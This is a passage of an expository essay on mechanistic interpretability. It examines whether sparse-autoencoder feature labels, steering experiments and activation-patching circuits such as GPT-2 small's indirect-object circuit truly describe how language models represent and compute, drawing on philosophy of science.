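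Peng and colleagues suggest that a probe that works from features starts at a disadvantage because an autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations. This accounts well for the results with plentiful data, but less well for the results with few examples, because if one feature matched the concept, a probe would only have to find that feature, and a handful of examples might be enough.

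Their main reply is that these tests judge dictionaries on the wrong task. In the tests, the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it, which many methods do well. A dictionary is more useful when the researcher is trying to discover the concept. Movva and colleagues, for instance, trained autoencoders on numerical summaries of texts and looked for features that predict how much attention a news headline attracts. The label of each such feature is then a hypothesis about what makes headlines attract attention.

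Researchers can test such a hypothesis on more headlines, and it may be true even if the feature misdescribes the network that produced the summaries, as was the case with the fat cells in Oh's diabetes example. For Peng and colleagues, discovery also includes the search for concepts that a language model uses to add numbers. That search is about the network itself, so outside data such as headlines can't confirm a feature's label, and researchers have to test it by intervening on the model.

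### The strong feature hypothesis

The most ambitious use of a dictionary would be to list all of a network's features and check whether each is safe. Smith argues that this plan relies on much more than the evidence supports. He accepts the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions. In the strong form, networks represent all or nearly all of their features this way. The strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation, so a large enough list of features would describe the whole computation.

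One objection is that there may be no natural list of simple concepts to find. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and it isn't obvious whether "greyhound" should have its own direction. Another objection is that a network may have internal variables that correspond to nothing in its input or output, like the counter a program uses to count how many times it has repeated a step. Such a variable would be hard for a labelling model to name if it is given only texts, even if the autoencoder had isolated the variable perfectly.

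Smith also argues, following Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, which may vary with context. In small Pythia models, Smith found features that seemed to carry the grammatical number of a noun in sentences with relative clauses. The texts that most strongly activated these features suggested something more specific, so a label based on those texts would have missed what the features did in the relative clauses.

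The last objection is that a network may know a rule without having a separate feature for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, such as a written rule, from tacit ones, which consist only in a system's dispositions to behave in certain ways. A network might move a chess knight correctly because many small circuits together produce legal moves, even though no direction represents the rule. A complete catalogue of features would then omit the rule. Even where a feature exists, it may explain little. Saying that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" doesn't explain how the network computes that feature.

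### Global representation

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that people confuse a functional sense of "representation", which concerns the role a state plays inside a model, with a relational sense, which concerns how the model relates to its target. He thinks deep networks do represent their targets in the relational sense, but that in general we have no good reason to believe they do so part by part. Their capacity to represent is "largely global", unlike that of a city map, where a square cut from the map still represents its district.

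Sullivan (*Do ML models represent their targets?*, 2023) also treats networks as representations that need not resemble what they represent, and compares them to highly idealized toy models. Kieval objects that people can interpret a toy model part by part but not a deep network, partly because neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. If superposition is correct, though, this shows only that neurons are the wrong parts to interpret, and directions in activation space might still be the right ones.

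If Duede is right about language models, the label "coffee" may not name any stable part of the network. It would still summarise when a dictionary unit is active, but it would not identify a part of how the network represents the world. On Smith's view, some labels can name real parts, but only if they come with a statement of the contexts in which they hold. Smith's view also implies that a missing feature does not show that the network lacks the corresponding knowledge.

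The stable features count against a sweeping version of Duede's claim, because many directions in GPT-2 reappear across runs, mostly disappear when the weights are random, and affect the model's predictions. His actual claim is more cautious. It concerns parts with stable meanings, and a direction can reappear across runs without having a single meaning. The unstable features fit his view better because the individual features differ from one run to the next. But the subspace they share is only part of the activation space, so they do not show that representation is global.

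The unstable features don't refute the strong feature hypothesis either. In the artificial experiment, the autoencoders failed to recover the 20 vectors that had been built into the plane. GPT-2 may likewise have individual features that the method cannot separate. But Bhalla and colleagues, whose work Gerasimov and colleagues discuss, argue that some concepts occupy several dimensions and have more than one valid set of directions. A network could use such a region as a whole, with no preferred directions inside it. Either possibility would produce unstable features in a reproducible subspace, so training more autoencoders of the same kind will not show which is true. Tacit knowledge in Dennett's sense would not show up in this comparison.

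For an unstable feature, then, the claim about the region is better supported. The feature's value on a given text is accurate only relative to a particular dictionary, as a longitude is accurate only relative to a chosen meridian, so the key has to specify the dictionary. A researcher who gives only the feature's label is attributing to GPT-2 a unit that almost none of the other 95 autoencoders found.

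## Steering: changing a network by adding to its activations

The label of an autoencoder feature usually comes from the texts that activate it, so researchers often check the label by steering. They turn the feature up while the model writes, and if the output changes as the label suggests, they take the label to be right. Engineers also use steering to control a model.

### Making a vector and clamping a feature

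A researcher can make a steering vector without an autoencoder. She collects texts that contain a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and texts that don't, and records the activations *h* at one layer for both groups. In the simplest method, which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, call difference-in-means, the vector is the average for the first group minus the average for the second:

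*v* = mean(*h*⁺) − mean(*h*⁻)

She then adds a multiple of *v* at that layer while the model generates text. Whatever the two groups share cancels out of *v*, but any difference between them remains. Suppose one coordinate tracks bridges and another tracks formality. If the bridge texts average (3, 2) and the other texts (1, 1), then *v* is (2, 1), and adding it makes the output more formal as well as more about bridges.

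To clamp an autoencoder feature is to hold it at a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the procedure. Software encodes the activation as a list of feature values, replaces one of them with α, decodes the list, and adds back the part of the activation that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the changed feature cancels, which leaves

*h*′ = *h* + (α − *z*)*d*,

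where *z* is the feature's original value and *d* its dictionary vector. So clamping also adds a vector, but the amount depends on how active the feature already was.

The best-known examples come from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), for which Adly Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Ronge and colleagues recount one in which the model was asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. Without steering, it answered "1. Walk." With a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" clamped to five times its maximum value, it answered "1. Walk across the bridge". When Templeton and colleagues clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a version of this model, Golden Gate Claude, for a day in May 2024.

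### From the output to the label

Raising a feature and getting more of a concept in the output isn't enough to show that the feature's label is right. A correctly labeled feature should have this effect, but other features can have it too. Feature 30028 could pass this test even though it tracks the letters "coff", and feature 9463 would have passed it even if it were only a way to change the output and didn't represent the concept.

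At the last step of a language model, it is easy to make a vector that changes the output without representing how the network works. This step scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that token. Adding the vector for "bridge" to the final activation raises the score of "bridge", and would do so even in a network with random weights.

### Hacking's electrons

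Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar inference. In *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking describes physicists who looked for quarks by measuring the electric charge on a niobium ball, which they adjusted by spraying the ball with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". In his more detailed example, physicists relied on known causal properties of electrons, such as charge and spin, to build an electron gun for studying the weak nuclear force. Hacking thought that using electrons as a tool to study something else was the best evidence that they exist.

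Hacking's argument supports belief in an entity, not in any particular theory of it. Members of one team may use the same electron gun while holding incompatible models of the electron. In steering, the label corresponds to the theory, so the argument would at most support the claim that a direction has dependable effects. Even that comparison is generous, because electrons existed before anyone sprayed them, whereas the researcher adds the vector herself. It remains an open question whether the network already had a corresponding pattern and used it.

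Several objections to Hacking's argument also apply to steering. David Resnik objected that people cannot know they are spraying electrons without accepting some theory of electrons. Similarly, someone who steered with feature 30028 only on prompts about drinks could keep believing that it was a coffee feature.

Axel Gelfert gave the example of quasi-particles, such as the "holes" in a semiconductor. Engineers move holes with electric fields and build transistors that depend on them, but a hole is the absence of an electron, and its behaviour is a collective effect of many electrons. A steering vector might likewise be a reliable way to control the joint effect of many parts of a network without corresponding to any one of them.

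Others, including Dudley Shapere, found the criterion too narrow because astronomers have good evidence for distant objects that nobody can manipulate. By the same reasoning, a failure to steer is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

### The replication on Llama

Ronge and colleagues tested how far Anthropic's findings generalise. They used publicly available autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, each with 32,768 features. Some quite abstract labels held up. After they turned up a feature labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness", the model continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a melancholy story. Other features behaved less predictably:

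| Label (shortened) | Prompt | Unaltered output | Output when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer at coefficient 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | A margarita | Coffee at 5, but tea and then coffee at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |
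| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | A sentence about camera settings | The exposure of the image | The word "exposure" disappears at −10 |

The last feature also affected a prompt about chemical experiments. The unaltered model wrote about protective glasses, while the altered one wrote about pouring chemicals properly. If Ronge and colleagues had stopped after this prompt, the label would have seemed correct. The camera prompt revealed the problem because steering should have different effects there depending on whether the feature tracks what the label describes or just the word "exposure".

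The tennis result is harder to interpret. The label may be wrong, or the steering may have been just strong enough to stop the model from choosing "baseball" but too weak to produce "tennis". The published examples are short completions sampled with a fixed random seed, and a slight change in the probabilities can change which word the model samples. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples and do not claim they are representative, so the examples show that steering can go wrong in these ways, but not how often.

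Labels also gave little help in choosing between features. Five features at layer 18 had labels about coffee, ranging from café culture to drinks in general. Ronge and colleagues picked ten terms to suit each label and compared the features' responses, after adjusting for differences in the features' overall strength. The matching feature responded most for only two of the five sets of terms. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" by itself.

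Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic text in early ones, and had little influence in late ones. An earlier Anthropic study of 29 features found that steering coefficients between −5 and 5 did not much harm a model's general abilities. Ronge and colleagues point out that features with hardly any effect would also produce this result.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

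Wu and colleagues compared methods on a larger scale. They took 500 concepts from autoencoder labels for each of two layers in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and had another language model write texts that did or did not contain each concept. They scored detection as the probability that a method gives a higher value to a text with the concept than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. For steering, a language model gave the output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any rating is low.

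| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

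Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. One possible reason is that a probe is trained to find the direction that best separates two groups of activations, which may not be the direction in which they differ. Suppose coordinate 1 holds the concept plus some unrelated quantity, and coordinate 2 holds only the unrelated quantity. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the unrelated quantity and reads the concept perfectly. But a change in the concept moves the activation only along (1, 0), so adding (1, −1) also changes coordinate 2 and disturbs whatever the network uses it for.

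The two autoencoder rows show the same pattern, since choosing the feature that best detected the concept in labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The detection scores need careful interpretation, because a simple word-counting classifier scored 0.914 without using the network's activations.

Prompting steered Gemma best. That result matters to an engineer choosing a method of control, but it has little bearing on whether a vector describes anything inside the model. Jørgensen and Hansen also note that developers had trained Gemma to follow instructions, which gave prompting an advantage.

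Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the comparison was unfair to autoencoders because their features were poorly labelled. They relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to features that were often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others, removed features with little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, clamping these features steered about as well as Wu and colleagues' LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting.

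Part of this improvement probably comes from easier concepts, since scores for prompting rose as well. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understood the simpler labels better. They also selected the best matches, whereas 100 features picked at random with their old labels scored about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported. Using one steering strength for all features can't explain the gap, because Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say that the original study used a single strength.

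Their most relevant result for representation is that filtering features by their influence on the output made only a modest difference. Features chosen only because they matched people's tags could still steer the model towards those topics. So a label based on activations can predict the effect of an intervention, at least when someone has checked the label against human judgements and kept the clearest cases.

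### Does a good label predict good steering?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether autoencoders whose features have more accurate labels also steer better. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with the usual score, which is how well labels predict when features are active, and measured steering with Wu and colleagues' ratings.

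They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The relation was strongest for the sparsest autoencoders (0.54) and absent or slightly reversed for the densest.

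Wang and colleagues next selected the features that most changed how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. This roughly doubled the steering scores; on Gemma 2 9B, for example, the score rose from 0.142 to 0.289. They report that the link with interpretability then vanished (τ = −0.07) and conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the best steering features. But that figure relates interpretability to the percentage improvement from selection, not to the steering score afterwards. An autoencoder that already steered well may have had less room to improve, so the result doesn't show that good labels are irrelevant to good steering.

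These are also averages over whole autoencoders, so they don't show what one can infer about a single feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, address that question with a proof and experiments, showing that no score computed only from observed activations and outputs can in general establish what an intervention will do.

A small example shows why. Suppose that in every text a network meets, two coordinates of the activation are equal, *x*₁ = *x*₂. Its later layers might compute

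*F* = *x*₂ + *c*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

for any number *c*. On natural text the bracket is zero, so the output is always *x*₂ and no amount of recording reveals *c*. A probe on *x*₁ would predict the output perfectly. But adding 1 to *x*₁ alone changes the output by *c*, which could be large, zero or negative. The steering vector has moved the activation to a place where natural text never takes it.

Researchers who have the network's weights can compute *c* from the gradient. Guo and colleagues did this for four language models on tasks such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". For that prompt, deleting the feature that their discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. Across the models, the gradient correctly predicted whether a deletion would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of the cases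 where the output changed. Probes were right in 17–35%. They did worse than chance largely because they read only the last token and so predicted no change for features active elsewhere, which counted as an error.

However, the gradient describes only small changes. It usually still predicted the effect well when Guo and colleagues added as much of a feature as they had ever observed. When they added five times that amount, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Anthropic clamped "transit infrastructure" at five times its maximum, so knowing the feature's ordinary influence might not have been enough to predict what Claude would write.

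### Whether the network treats features separately

One kind of intervention, removing features at their natural values, stays closer to what the network ordinarily does. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed different subsets of the 16 most active features for each prompt in this way and tested how well the combined effect matched the sum of the features' separate effects. For comparison, they rotated the 16 vectors into other combinations that spanned the same subspace and had the same total.

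In all 18 combinations of model and task, the separate effects added up better for the autoencoder's features than for the rotated ones. For subject–verb agreement in the language model Mistral-7B, the separate effects left about 2% of the variation unexplained for the autoencoder's features and 12% for the rotated ones.

The result supports the view that the autoencoder divides activations in a way that partly matches how the later layers use them. If the features were arbitrary ways of intervening on a region of activation space, there would be no obvious reason for them to do better than other ways of intervening on the same region. The result does not confirm any label, since the features' effects could add up neatly even if the features stood for things nobody has named. Random rotations are also a weak comparison, and another dictionary might do better. In some tasks, pairs of features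 interacted noticeably, so their effects were not fully separate.

### Writing the description first

In all the studies above, researchers look for a direction the network already uses. Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, instead chose the directions in advance and trained the network to adopt them. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 coordinates in Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as flags for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Each flag was meant to be high when the model's text required its concept, even if the word for it never appeared, and near zero otherwise.

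In the first stage of training, Ye and Cui inserted the correct flag values at every layer so that the model could learn to use them. In the second, they stopped inserting the values and penalised the model for failing to produce them itself, while it continued to learn to predict text. The model could still store information about dogs in its 3,056 other coordinates, so it could have avoided the penalty by producing the flags without using them to predict text.

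In the published examples, the model used the concepts that were forced on. When asked for a funny story with "animals" forced on and "dogs" forced off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. With "programming", "animals" and "dogs" all forced on, it wrote about a dog learning to code. Ye and Cui illustrate this control only with sample texts and report no score for it, so its reliability is uncertain.

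Ye and Cui also trained probes to find the five concepts in the other 3,056 coordinates. Average accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 82.3% for probes on all the coordinates of the original model. For finance, a concept without a flag, accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%. This suggests that the model had moved some of its information about the five concepts into the flags. Ye and Cui argue that a second copy wastes space the model could use for something else. That would explain the drop, but much of the information remained outside the flags.

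Here the description came first, and training changed the network to fit it. The flags resemble Sartori's model hull for a ship that doesn't exist yet, whose key gives instructions for building it. Once the ship exists, someone can also use the hull to describe it and to check whether the builders followed the design. The flag values and the probes provide that check for Phi-3-Mini. For example, the flags were unreliable in the first four layers, so the description is false there. We also can't learn from the retrained model how the original represented dogs.

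### What success and failure show

Successful steering shows how adding a particular vector at a particular layer, by a particular amount, changes the output on the prompts tested. This is a causal claim about an altered network. The result is evidence for one account of a feature when the other accounts predict a different result, as with "coffin" and "casket".

Removing the amount of a feature already present in an activation is usually more informative than adding a large amount of it. If the model is about to write "coffee" and stops when a researcher deletes the feature, something already in the activation was contributing to that word. The Swedish breakfast test was similar, but it did more than delete a feature. Even deletion alone would show only that the feature contributes, since its vector may overlap with several patterns the network uses.

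Steering can fail for several reasons. The feature's label may be wrong, or the strength or layer may be badly chosen. The network may also hold the same information elsewhere and work without the feature. On Freiesleben's criterion, a part of the network represents a concept only if it has a functional role, but one failed steering attempt does not establish that the part has no such role.

A failure to steer is more informative when another vector succeeds at the same layer. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, ReFT-r1 steered far better than autoencoder features at the same layers of the same models, so those layers have directions that produce many of the concepts. The autoencoders may have missed these directions, or people may have chosen the wrong features because of their labels. But Wu and colleagues trained the ReFT-r1 vectors partly to produce the desired text, and such training can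 find a direction that steers the output even if the network never uses it on its own.

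## Circuits found by patching activations

Activation patching inserts values into a network from its own run on another text, whereas steering adds a vector the researcher chooses, often in an amount the network would never produce by itself. Researchers use patching to find the parts of a network that matter for a task. They draw these parts as a circuit, a diagram with arrows showing which parts influence which others, and use the results of the interventions as evidence for the diagram.

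Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate patching with a model that knows where famous landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and store its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum sentence again, but replace the activation of one part with the value stored in step 1.

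If the model now answers "Paris", the replaced part carried something that distinguishes the two sentences and that later layers use. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the method, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because a part can matter even if patching it alone has no effect. Suppose the model answers "Paris" only if two parts both carry the Eiffel Tower's value. Patching that value into just one of them in the Colosseum run would leave the answer at "Rome". *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, takes an unchanged answer to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, which would be wrong here. A researcher could find both parts by patching in the other direction, since putting the Colosseum's value into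 either part of the Eiffel Tower run would remove "Paris". If either part alone were enough for "Paris", patching into the Colosseum run would reveal both parts, and patching into the Eiffel Tower run would reveal neither.

### The indirect-object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit. It studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one name. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

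Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which are the parts of the model that move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, from each token up to that point. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that token, or the more it "attends" to it. The head adds up information from the tokens in proportion to these weights and writes the result into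 the residual stream, a running total that all later parts of the model read.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence of the same form that had three unrelated names and therefore no right answer. In this variant, called path patching, the replacement could affect the final scores directly but not through any other head. A few heads in the last layers had a large effect, three of them in favour of the right name. The researchers then found four heads that affect the queries of those three, and traced what those four depend on.

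| Heads | Proposed role | Evidence for the role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers (3) | Copy the name they attend to into the output | If they attended only to one name, that name would be among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head |
| Negative name movers (2) | Lower the score of the name they attend to | The same test with the sign reversed gives 98%, against 12% |
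| S-inhibition heads (4) | Reduce the name movers' attention to the subject, "John" | After patching, the name movers attend more to the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Signal where the repeated name first occurred | In random text, they attend to earlier copies of the current token |
| Induction heads, fed by previous-token heads | Give the same signal by another route | In repeated random text, they attend to the token after the earlier copy |
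| Backup name movers (8) | Copy the name when the name movers are missing | They affect the output directly once the name movers are gone |

The last column is necessary because patching shows that a head matters for the task, but not what the head does. A head could raise the score of "Mary" by copying the name, by suppressing "John", or by passing on a signal that a later part of the network uses. The copying test separates these possibilities for the name movers because it uses the head's weights and doesn't depend on the sentences in the task.

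Researchers can also use patching to find out what a head does if they choose the second sentence well. The S-inhibition heads might pass on which name occurs twice, or where that name first occurred. Wang and colleagues found that both signals matter but that position matters more. They traced the position signal to the duplicate-token and induction heads. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with that position changed, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. This supports a claim about the content of these heads' signal, that it is a position and not a name.

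A head known for one function may play a different role in a particular circuit. Induction heads normally continue repeated sequences. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, gives the example of an induction head that makes "sat" more likely after "the cat sat on the mat. The cat". In the indirect-object circuit, induction heads help locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the S-inhibition heads read this signal, and they omitted some checks on the duplicate-token heads for lack of time.

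### Testing the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely its performance matches the full model's, by switching off every attention head outside the circuit and running the model on the task. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance.

Faithfulness alone does not show that a circuit is complete. If a network has two copies of a mechanism and either is enough, a circuit with only one copy can still be faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the resulting logit differences. Removing random heads or a whole group had similar effects on both. But when they searched for the heads whose removal would make the two results differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the intact model's logit difference. The sets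 of heads they found came from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

A smaller circuit, without the negative and backup heads, was more faithful than the larger one, scoring within 0.1 of the full model. But it did worse on the completeness tests that removed random heads or whole groups of heads. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have preferred the circuit that leaves out more of the mechanism.

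The diagram also omits the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Wang and colleagues left these layers running in all their main experiments. In a preliminary check, GPT-2 small could still do the task after losing any one of them except the first, but not after losing all the later ones at once. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads contribute while the rest of the network works normally.

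The results also depend on how researchers switch parts off. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists four ways: setting an activation to zero, to its average, to a random value, or to its value on another input. Suppose an activation is 6 for one answer and 4 for the other, and a later part subtracts 5 to get +1 or −1. If researchers set the activation to its average, 5, the later part gets 0, which doesn't favor either answer. If they set it to zero, the later part gets −5, a result it never normally produces. Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero made the results too noisy, so they used averages over the sentences with three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name.

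Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that small changes in the ablation method have large effects on faithfulness scores. They conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation method. A score of 87% therefore describes the circuit only under one particular test, so the key to the circuit diagram has to include that test.

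### The diagram as a model of a mechanism

Philosophers who defend this kind of work often start from James Woodward's interventionist account of causation. As Millière and Buckner present it, *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if and only if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y*, or the probability of its values, while all other variables stay fixed. Path patching comes close to this definition because it keeps other heads from passing on the change. An arrow in the circuit then stands for a direct effect among attention heads, although the effect may still pass through feed-forward layers.

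A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon, so a list of causes is not enough. Millière and Buckner contrast this with redescription. One could write a language model as a single enormous mathematical function, which would describe it completely and correctly but wouldn't explain why the model answers "Mary".

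Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* applies two strategies from the philosophy of biology to networks. Decomposition divides a task into smaller operations, and localization assigns each operation to a part of the system. Wang and colleagues did both when they divided the task into finding, discarding and copying names and assigned these steps to heads. Rabiza also notes that scientists often present mechanisms as diagrams with labelled arrows. His main example is a circuit that detects curves in an image classifier. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI traced how simple line detectors in this circuit combine into curve detectors. They also aimed to build the inferred algorithm into a new network from scratch, which would test whether their description leaves out anything essential.

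In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, because training gives the parts roles that no programmer planned. They think methods such as LIME, which explain one output at a time, cannot show how a system will behave on new kinds of input. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple with a "phone" label stuck on it as a phone. Researchers could explain this error after they found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

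The indirect-object circuit leads to a prediction of this kind. If GPT-2 small rules out "John" because the name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The result supports the claim that the model detects repeated names but doesn't show which heads do so.

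On the mechanistic reading, the diagram has much of what the coffee feature's label lacked. Its boxes stand for named heads, its arrows stand for measured effects, and a patch with no effect would be evidence against an arrow. The diagram would qualify as a representation even on substantive accounts, since people can read its parts as parts of the network. This reading doesn't guarantee that the diagram is accurate, and several later findings bear on whether it is.

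### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, they expected the circuit to fail. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They suggest this comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test the suggestion.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains part of the effect differently. The two negative name movers normally lower the score of a name that the name movers have promoted. Without the name movers, these two heads suppress the name less, which makes up for some of the loss. They account for 39% of the self-repair on this task, so part of the apparent backup can be explained without a reserve copy of the name mover.

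Self-repair also occurs outside sentences about Mary and John. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in the language model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, other parts of the model partly compensated when the head was removed. The same effect appeared in other model families and sizes.

Removing a head can make it look unimportant even if it normally contributes most of the result. This happens because the other heads change to compensate in these experiments, whereas Woodward's definition requires all other variables to stay fixed. Path patching blocks this compensation, so it measures what a head contributes in a normal run, while removing the head measures how well the network performs without it.

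### The subspace illusion

Patching can also make a direction look important when the network doesn't use it. Researchers often want to patch a single direction instead of a whole head or layer, because one part may carry several kinds of information. For a direction *v* of length one, the formula is:

patched activation = base + (source·*v* − base·*v*)*v*

The base is the activation in the run that the researcher alters, and the source is the activation from the other run. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (*c*, *d*), and the network's output is *d*. The base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). So *c* distinguishes the two inputs but doesn't affect the output. Changing *d* would change the output, but *d* is zero in both runs.

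When *v* lies along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, the source's component along *v* is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, a difference of √2. Adding √2*v* = (1, 1) to the base gives (0, 1).

| What the researcher patches | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| *c* alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| *d* alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

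The diagonal patch turns a difference in *c* into a change in *d* by opening a route that is idle in both normal runs. Someone who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that the network stores the distinction along the diagonal and uses it. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in a feed-forward layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. This layer computes 3,072 numbers but adds only 768 to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. They trained a direction so that patching it would make the model behave as if the two names were swapped, and measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means the model gives the wrong name a higher logit on average.

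| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

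In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, as in the example with *c* and *d*. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a faithful representation of the names' positions. They conclude that patching a direction can work but needs further evidence.

### The reply

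In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that real activations usually vary partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that truly represents something may include an ignored part. On their view, the finding isn't false just because removing that part weakens the effect.

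Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper to show that the test can reject good explanations. The network turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third value carries the signal, so patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5. After they removed the part of the patched direction that the output ignores, the same patch gave only 1.8.

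This calculation is weaker than it looks because the vector that remains, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has a length of about 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of one. Rescaling the vector to that length makes the patch give 5 again, so the good direction passes. But the supposedly illusory direction, a mixture of the first two values, also passes, so the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions.

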